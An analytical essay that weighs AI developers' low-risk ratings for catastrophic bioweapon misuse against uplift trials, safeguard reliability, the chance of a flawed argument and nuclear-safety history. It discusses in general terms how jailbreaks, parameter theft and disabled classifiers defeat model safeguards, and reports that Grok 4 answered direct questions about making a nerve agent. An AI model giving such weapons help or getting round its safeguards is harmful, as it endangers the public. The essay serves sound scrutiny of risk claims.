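# How far to trust AI developers' claims that catastrophic misuse is very unlikely

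## What developers claim and what the words mean

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence means people deliberately using an AI system to cause mass death or comparable damage. The companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, test those models for abilities that would help an attacker. They publish their conclusions mainly in system cards, each of which accompanies the release of a single model. Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports, which cover everything it runs, including models that only its own staff can use. The conclusion on each danger is usually a risk rating, a short phrase such as "low" or "very low", generally without a number.

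### Why biology comes first

Biological weapons dominate these assessments, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why in some detail. Knowledge is a large part of what a would-be attacker lacks, and a language model supplies it. Radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on materials that are hard to get, so the company narrowed its analysis from "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) to chemical and biological weapons, though it still works with the US Department of Energy on the nuclear side. Chemical weapons rank below biological ones because a pathogen with pandemic potential spreads without further effort from the attacker. An attacker using chemical weapons would probably have to mount many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, and each would give the authorities a chance to step in.

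Anthropic concedes that terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. It still puts biology first, arguing that a successful attack could do great harm and that defences are weak. An attack might come without early warning, and there is no equivalent of a software patch for protecting a population.

The company also separates known weapons from novel ones. For known weapons, it worries that a model might give individuals or small groups with modest resources the abilities of experts. For novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, it worries about better-funded teams that already have experts. It rates these dangers differently, and a headline about "the bioweapons risk" can easily conflate them.

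When Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from people misusing its models, the rating covers chemical and biological weapons but not cyberattacks. The February risk report has four categories of catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern sabotage by AI models themselves and the automation of research. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in November 2026, also covers cyber in a separate chapter from catastrophic thresholds, as *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, shows. Yet Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists cyber operations, alongside biological misuse and five other kinds of harm, among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

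### Uplift, thresholds and safeguards

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources available. In one trial, reported in the February risk report, Anthropic calculated it as a ratio of average scores. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, and Anthropic gives the ratio as 2.53. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the score was 42% and the ratio 1.7. Every plan still contained critical failures, and someone with a written plan is still far from having a weapon.

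Uplift depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. If search engines and rival chatbots improve, a model's uplift shrinks even though its capabilities haven't changed.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. In the trial just described, Anthropic had set the threshold at a ratio of 2.8. Opus 4 fell short of it, but the company applied the stronger protections anyway because, across all its evidence, it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need" for them. In practice, the threshold that matters is defined in words, as whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI has a similar threshold, which it calls "High". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its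 future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, reported that the company calls the worry behind it "novice uplift".

Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from helping with misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that defeat the safeguards, often get around refusals, so some developers add blocking classifiers. These are separate models that scan inputs and outputs and cut off dangerous exchanges. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions. It also guards the model's parameters against theft. Some vetted customers use the model without the classifiers. In February these included a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

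By late 2026, Anthropic offered this arrangement as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Deciding what to block in biology is hard because a dangerous task can look like ordinary research. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

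All of this requires the developer to control access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives up that control because anyone can download the parameters. The developer can then neither monitor nor withdraw them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that whoever controls the parameters can easily switch the safeguards off. Theft has the same effect on a closed model, so a claim about safeguards is always partly a claim about computer security.

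### From "it can't" to "we stop it"

A developer can argue in two ways that its model will not contribute to a catastrophe. The inability argument is that the model cannot give dangerous help. The safeguards argument is that the model can, or might be able to, give such help, but safeguards prevent it.

Until spring 2025, the leading companies based their safety claims on their models' inability to help with catastrophic misuse. Within about three months, they shifted to relying on safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with its stricter protections. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its High capability level. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July and GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind took a similar step for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI, which had released Grok 4 in July,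 announced in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, documented this sequence at the time. It also judged that the companies' published test results had never supported their claims that the previous generation (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-pro) lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

This change affects what evidence an outsider needs to assess the claims. With the inability argument, they need to know how good the model is at its best. If it really cannot help an attacker, a jailbreak or a theft does little harm. The safeguards argument doesn't rely on the model being unable to help, so the evidence has to cover each route by which an attacker might get that help, such as a jailbreak, a stolen account, a stolen copy of the model, or a classifier left off by mistake. In remarks that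 Nolan quotes, Heidecke said that even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would not be sufficient: "We basically need, like, near perfection."

Anthropic's version of the safeguards argument also assumes that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works briefly, or that makes the model's answers worse, would not help him much. The company says it cannot be confident of this, because someone might extract a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. The classifiers would still offer some protection in that case, but the company is less confident in them.

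The developers also hedged their admission, saying that their models *might* have reached the threshold. In February Anthropic wrote that its better-protected models "potentially do meet" it and that its uncertainty was high. The company does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn a protocol into a result. It can also test only on stand-in tasks, since it cannot have people build the real thing. These are good reasons to be as uncertain about reassuring conclusions as about alarming ones.

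Anthropic still uses the inability argument for its weaker models, which run without the stricter protections, and for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not stand in for the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Much of the current debate is about this kind of claim. Because Anthropic already treats several models as able to help novices with known weapons, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card, an outside critique, concentrates on whether the models can replace or accelerate experts. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below the line for novel weapons, but complains that nobody outside can tell what result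 would have put it above, which makes the inability argument hard to disprove.

### The claims side by side

The table sets Anthropic's position in autumn 2026 beside the claims with which the other three companies made their switch in summer 2025.

| Developer | Model | Claim | Probability of catastrophe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Treated as having the dangerous ability; protections keep the risk "low, but still not negligible" | None | Anthropic |
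| Anthropic, novel weapons | Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Below the capability threshold | None reported | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | Might have the ability; classifiers block bad outputs; security risks "sufficiently minimized" | None reported | AI Lab Watch |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Might have the ability; safeguards and the security its own framework recommends are in place | None reported | AI Lab Watch |
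| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025, claim made in August) | Might have the ability; filters are in place; a "motivated non-state actor" could not steal the model | None reported; xAI gives only a rate of answers to harmful requests, 0% normally and 1% with a jailbreak | AI Lab Watch |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have released newer models since, so their rows show how their arguments changed but are a poor guide to their current claims. Even in 2025, the companies made similarly worded claims on very unequal evidence. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their classifiers, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. AI Lab Watch called xAI's claims dubious, partly because Grok 4 answered direct questions about making a nerve agent, but allowed that xAI might have deliberately made its filters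 narrow.

AI Lab Watch's only comment on the rest of the industry, which includes Meta and the Chinese open-weight developers, was that companies outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". This is a sweeping judgement of their effort and doesn't cover what each company claims. But a developer that releases its model's parameters publicly can make fewer claims, because it cannot rely on classifiers or user vetting. It can still argue that the model is unable to help attackers or adds little to what they already have.

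In the table, "negligible" appears only where Anthropic says a risk is not negligible. People who repeat that a developer considers the risk negligible have often supplied the word themselves. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A few lines later, the same summary describes every category with the phrase "risks are low", so a hurried reader could easily miss the qualifications.

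The rating for known weapons also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" by September. In its August risk report, Anthropic described the most serious risks as still low but not as low as before, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a long gap in its own filters, the subject of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No outsider can tell whether the probability behind the rating doubled or rose a hundredfold.

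### Whose risk: marginal and absolute

Developers use two measures when they rate risk. Marginal risk is the risk that one company's models add to what would exist without them. Absolute risk, as developers use the term, is the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices.

A developer's marginal risk can be far lower than the total risk from the industry. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with no safeguards, and together these models double the chance of an attack. Removing any one model would barely change that chance, because an attacker would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk was close to zero, even though the industry as a whole was dangerous. A low marginal rating also becomes easier to get as other companies become more careless.

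The companies have built this reasoning into their policies. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without any, according to passages that AI Lab Watch reproduces. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act. This is sensible, because one company's restraint does little good if attackers can use a competitor's model instead. But it means that whether a company keeps the safeguards it describes may depend on what its rivals do.

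Absolute risk is the more demanding measure, and Anthropic deserves some credit for applying its February rating to both. But absolute risk in this sense assumes that every company behaves like Anthropic, while the actual industry includes open-weight models and companies with weaker filters. Neither measure gives the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic next year, which a member of the public might want to know.

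### A number, a period and a size of harm

Nobody can check or act on a claim that the risk is "very low" unless it includes at least a probability, the period that probability covers, and the amount of damage in question.

Take a 1% chance per year of an event on the scale of COVID-19. The 1% is purely for illustration; no developer has given it. For the damage, Anthropic collects several estimates of what the pandemic cost. The United Nations forecast in mid-2020 that the world would lose nearly $8.5 trillion of output over two years. A later estimate, built on figures from the International Monetary Fund, put lost output at $13.8 trillion by 2024, alongside 7 to 13 million excess deaths. For the United States alone, counting health and lives as well as output, the Institute for Progress arrived at about $16 trillion. Ten trillion dollars is then a moderate round figure. The expected loss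 is the probability multiplied by the damage:

0.01 per year × $10 trillion = $100 billion per year.

The same 1% chance also means an expected 70,000 to 130,000 deaths a year. Most people would call a 1% chance low, and many would call it very low. They might use the same words for a chance of one in 100,000, where the expected loss is $100 million a year, a thousandth as much. A government should respond quite differently to these two risks, but it can't distinguish them if a developer says only that the risk is "very low".

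The period matters about as much. A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to 9.6% over ten years, whereas a risk of 1% per decade is only about 0.1% a year, with an expected annual loss of $10 billion. The size of the harm can matter more than both. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms as severe as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it declines to tie the term to any legal definition. An engineered pathogen ten times as destructive as COVID-19 would have the same expected loss at a tenth of the probability. A developer's share of the risk also matters, since it is responsible mainly for what it adds. If a model raised the yearly chance from 1% to 1.1%, it would add $10 billion a year to the expected loss. Anthropic accepts that attribution is a separate question and says the answer would depend on the case.

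This matters because Anthropic uses the ratings as more than a rough signal. With the low ratings in mind, it believes that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test compares quantities, but Anthropic has described the risks with adjectives rather than numbers.

A company might reasonably prefer a vague word to a made-up number, because with so much uncertainty about attackers and tacit knowledge, a single figure could look far more precise than it is. A range would address much of that worry. Anthropic has published a number for one part of the risk. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. In February the company could compare that forecast with experience. It knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, though the ones its paid hackers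 found in private had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

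## How small a probability an argument can support

Suppose a developer replaced "very low" with a number and announced that its models had a one in a million chance of contributing to a catastrophe in any given year. It would still have to defend that figure with an argument about what attackers lack, what the model can give them and how well the safeguards work. The argument might be wrong, and when the stated probability is this small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the figure.

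### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much it matters. They start from the observation that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's own reasoning is sound. Readers need the probability without that condition. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The ordinary rules of probability then give:

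P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe given that the report's reasoning holds, which is the figure in the report. P(A) is the probability that the reasoning holds, and P(not A) is the probability that it has a serious flaw. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the reasoning is flawed. This last probability can't be taken from the report, because the report's figure depends on that reasoning.

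Suppose the argument gives one in a million a year, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and leaves a risk of one in a thousand a year if it is. The total is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

Including the possibility of a flaw in the developer's argument, the annual probability of catastrophe is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the stated one in a million. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected loss rises from $10 million a year to $110 million. About nine-tenths of the total probability comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the same argument would hardly lower the total. If the developer revised its figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

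The result depends heavily on the two numbers that the report leaves out. Here the stated risk is one in a million throughout:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Yearly risk if it is flawed | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 101 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

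If the developer had estimated the risk at 1% a year, the same chance of a flaw would leave the total at almost exactly 1%. The formula therefore weakens a claim that the risk is "negligible" much more than a claim that it is "low". Readers can still take "very low" to mean one in a thousand, but taking it to mean one in ten million requires more trust in the developer's reasoning than almost any reasoning deserves.

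Ord and colleagues used retractions of biomedical papers, most of which come from honest mistakes, to estimate how often careful arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a minimum, because many papers with serious errors are never retracted. A developer's risk assessment deals with a new technology, unknown attackers and dangerous tasks that the developer can test only through stand-ins, so the chance that it is seriously flawed is probably higher than 1%.

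### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can go wrong at three levels, and Ord and colleagues treat them separately. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies that knowledge to the case at hand, and the calculation turns the model into a number. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

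With 99% confidence at each level, the argument still has a 3% chance of being flawed.

Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from heat conduction and got 20 to 40 million years. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory but the wrong model. They left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Arguments can also fail through miscalculation. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts calculate more reliably, but not by many orders of magnitude.

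The argument for an AI model's safety can also fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The belief that novices lack tacit knowledge and can't learn it from a chatbot is close to a theory, and experts disagree about it. Anthropic's assumption that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks is part of the argument's model. So is the assumption that the classifiers are switched on, which turned out to be false for a very large number of contractor chats. A mistake in scoring an uplift trial would be a calculation error.

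Even if a developer chooses cautious values by assuming an unusually skilled attacker and an unusually leaky classifier, it can still miss an attack route that its model leaves out.

### If the argument fails, is the risk still small?

The main objection is that the risk may be low even if the argument for it is flawed. Finding a mistake in a safety report does not make any terrorist more able to grow a pathogen. If the yearly risk is one in a million whether or not the argument holds, the flaw makes no difference, as the last row of the table shows. On this view, the whole effect comes from the one in a thousand, which is an arbitrary number.

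The objection's arithmetic is correct, but a low value for P(X|not A) needs evidence that does not come from the failed argument. For biological weapons, the rarity of past attacks is such evidence, because it doesn't depend on how well the classifiers work. However, nearly all of that history comes from a time when attackers had no capable model to consult, so it is weak evidence of how rare attacks would be if they had one and the safeguards had failed.

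Critics of the developers need evidence as well. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence and then relies on the enormous stakes. This is a fair complaint against anyone who puts the probability at one in a thousand without supporting it. It applies less to misuse of AI than to more exotic dangers, because the developers themselves treat some models as potentially able to help novices make known weapons. The mechanism is plausible, and the disagreement is about how often it would lead to a catastrophe.

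A flawed argument might have overstated the risk rather than understated it, but an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, and it can rise by far more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts an extreme case, in which a physicist said that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

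Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. In their example, a report estimates a probability of one in a billion, and they raise it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong to raise it, the weighted average of the two figures is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### When safeguards multiply

Adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first can reduce argument error. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. In the worked example, this brings the total back down to about 1.1 in a million.

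Safeguards work in the same way. Imagine that an attacker has to get past refusal training, a blocking classifier and the staff who monitor accounts, and that each fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying gives one in a million. The full rule, however, is:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that both have)

Multiplying the failure rates of the three safeguards is correct only if the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that disables all three, the combined failure rate is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than the one in a million that multiplication gives. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same event could also disable would not lower this rate.

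Software engineers once hoped to get extreme reliability by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how much this hope depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If they fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

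In the best-known test of independence, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give one reason in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. Still, in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several versions brings some gain over using one.

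The problem is probably worse in AI misuse, because attackers search for the hard inputs. A phrasing that gets a disguised request past the model's training may also get it past a classifier trained on similar examples. Theft of the parameters is the most obvious shared cause of failure, since it defeats all three safeguards at once. Order screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA is a more independent barrier. It still works after a theft, though a capable model might help the thief evade it.

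Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits this kind of multiplication. Under its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), an operator whose backup systems could fail from a common cause should generally claim no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best that current data can support for a simple system, and it may allow only one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for complex or novel ones. It would consider a better figure in exceptional cases if the operator had very good data. If OpenAI's head of safety systems is right that one in 100,000 is not good enough, his company needs a reliability that ONR would hesitate to accept even for simple equipment.

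The chance of a catastrophe can be much lower than a safeguard's failure rate, because someone must also attempt an attack and succeed in carrying it out. But a developer that relies on those steps being unlikely has to give evidence that they are. The steps may not be independent, because a model that helps with planning may also help with laboratory work.

If four developers rate the risk as low and all of them assume that novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge, their ratings together provide little more evidence than one would alone.

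### What a clean record can show

Developers might also point out that nothing terrible has happened so far. Statisticians have a simple way to measure how much reassurance such a record provides. Suppose that n independent trials each carry the same probability p of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

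(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its probability. If the true probability were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of complication rates of zero. With 95% confidence, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out only a risk above 1%.

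To bound a yearly risk at one in 10,000, a developer would need n to be 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000 event-free system-years. A system-year is one comparable system in use for one year. The four companies that began relying on safeguards in the middle of 2025 had accumulated about six between them by late 2026. The approximation is inaccurate for so few trials, so the exact equation is needed, and it gives an upper bound of about 39% a year. Nobody believes the risk is close to that, but the reasons for thinking it lower have to come from evidence other than the clean record.

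Counting users instead of systems doesn't help. If a billion people use a model for a year without a catastrophe, the rule bounds the risk at three in a billion per user. Across a billion users, that still allows up to three catastrophes a year. The number of users cancels out because the world has been observed for only one year.

Two papers criticize the rule and give good reasons not to treat 3/n as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know about a risk, since a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when used in a later decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, as they might when multiplying the probabilities of each step of an attack.

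Anyone who uses prior knowledge to support a claim of very low probability must still justify that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts from ignorance, and sees a system run for some period without failure, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Six system-years without failure would then justify even odds on six more. They add that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it has even odds of lasting a million hours only if he more or less believed this before the test, and they insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

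### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers testing one copy would therefore expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still expect to wait 114 years.

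Finding and fixing faults is a slow way to make a system very reliable, because the worst faults tend to show up early and later fixes help less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system under test. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times, so each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would show that it had not. A developer that patches a jailbreak faces a similar problem.

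A system can be much safer than anyone can prove in advance. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew this from long use of many copies. Before that experience, a sceptic would have been right to doubt the claim even though it was true.

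Cheaper computing has helped somewhat since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of testing. The doubt is then about the test itself, particularly whether it can be trusted to recognise a failure. An AI developer can likewise send millions of automated attacks at its classifiers, but how much the results show depends on how accurately software grades the answers and how closely the attacks resemble a real attacker's. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set any universal numerical limit. How strong a claim can be depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Where the evidence is insufficient, they think people should decide openly what risk is acceptable instead of overstating the technical case.

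### When models and attackers change

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and they knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict how it would do in another. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes over time, even more testing is necessary, because testers have to measure the rate again at each stage.

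AI models and the conditions in which they are used both change within months. Years in which models were too weak to help an attacker provide no evidence about safeguards on models that can help one. Attackers also learn, and a published jailbreak can let anyone get past a safeguard that worked a month earlier.

A risk can rise for years while the record stays clean. If a yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe is about 97%. The risk in the sixth year alone would be 3.2%, more than in the previous five combined.

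A developer's experience with earlier releases has the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts with no knowledge of a method's reliability, the chance that it will succeed again after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models would leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh is not safe enough. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh is the same kind of product as the others, but developers release new models largely because those models can do more.

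Records are more useful for smaller, more frequent events. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against its predictions about lesser accidents, and Anthropic's forecast about public universal jailbreaks can be checked this way. The record covers six months without one. A jailbreak can stay open for weeks, so the days are not independent trials. Counting the record as six monthly trials gives an upper bound of 39% again, which is too high to confirm the forecast ceiling of 10 to 20%. If every day were an independent trial, the bound would be about 1.7%, well under that ceiling.

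## The record of official low-risk assurances in other technologies

Nuclear regulators, a space agency, a farm ministry and an aircraft maker have all told the public that a catastrophe was very unlikely, as AI developers do now. Enough time has passed to compare the earlier assurances with what happened.

### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which involved sixty people over three years. Before it was finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over as regulator. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For a hundred reactors together, the study put the yearly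 chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million, and said a meteor was about as likely to kill that many in an American population centre.

The team had little direct evidence. American commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record excludes only a risk above 1.5% per reactor-year, which is 300 times the published figure. The rest of the reassurance came from two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or doesn't. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it. With failure rates for the parts, engineers can use these trees to calculate the probability of accidents that nobody has seen. The team admitted that it could not prove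 the trees complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed anything important.

Fault trees refined a much cruder method. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put its reactors' yearly chance of catastrophic failure at one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of three subsystems, each expected to fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the failure rates of three AI safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred gives the same result, and it also assumes that the failures are independent. Raju's counterexample is the Fukushima plant in Japan, where a single tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

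Critics attacked the study as soon as it appeared, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a conscientious and honest effort and wanted the NRC to use its methods more widely. They could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they concluded that its error bounds, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of five, were "greatly understated". The study had handled shared causes of failure badly, and its reasons for dismissing fires and earthquakes did not convince the reviewers. It had also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make real plants safer than the study calculated.

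The reviewers were harshest about the executive summary, the part most people read, and complained of its "soothing tone". Its charts compared nuclear accidents with other dangers but counted only deaths soon after the accident, and the staff had ignored repeated requests to label these "early fatalities".

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. Two months later, a cooling malfunction and human error melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. About 50 American plants were running when it appeared, so the chance of a meltdown at any of them in the three and a half years before the accident was just under 1%. But the accident also restored the study's reputation. The study had identified small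 leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and both played a part at Three Mile Island, as an NRC history notes.

### Predicted and observed core damage

Reactors have now run long enough for a broader check of such assurances, but the result depends on what counts as an accident. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the three significant accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) starts from the same three but notes that three cores melted at Fukushima, which could make the total five. Raju adds partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also includes experimental reactors.

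| Who counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 18,500 | 1 in 6,200 |
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, with each melted core separate | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
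| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

All these rates are higher than one in 20,000, by a factor of between three and about ten. How badly that damages the 1975 figure depends on the count. If accidents are independent and λ is the number expected, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly n of them:

P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

If the accident rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, Raju's 15,247 reactor-years should have produced 0.76 accidents. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, of six or more one in 7,000, and of eight or more one in 700,000. Raju defends counting the Fukushima cores separately, since each reactor also contributes its own years to the total. But one wave hit all three, so the last figure exaggerates how unlikely the accidents were. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability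 of nuclear accidents?*, reject the assumption that accidents are independent. In their model, which gives recent events more weight, Fukushima raised the risk of a meltdown somewhere in the following year tenfold.

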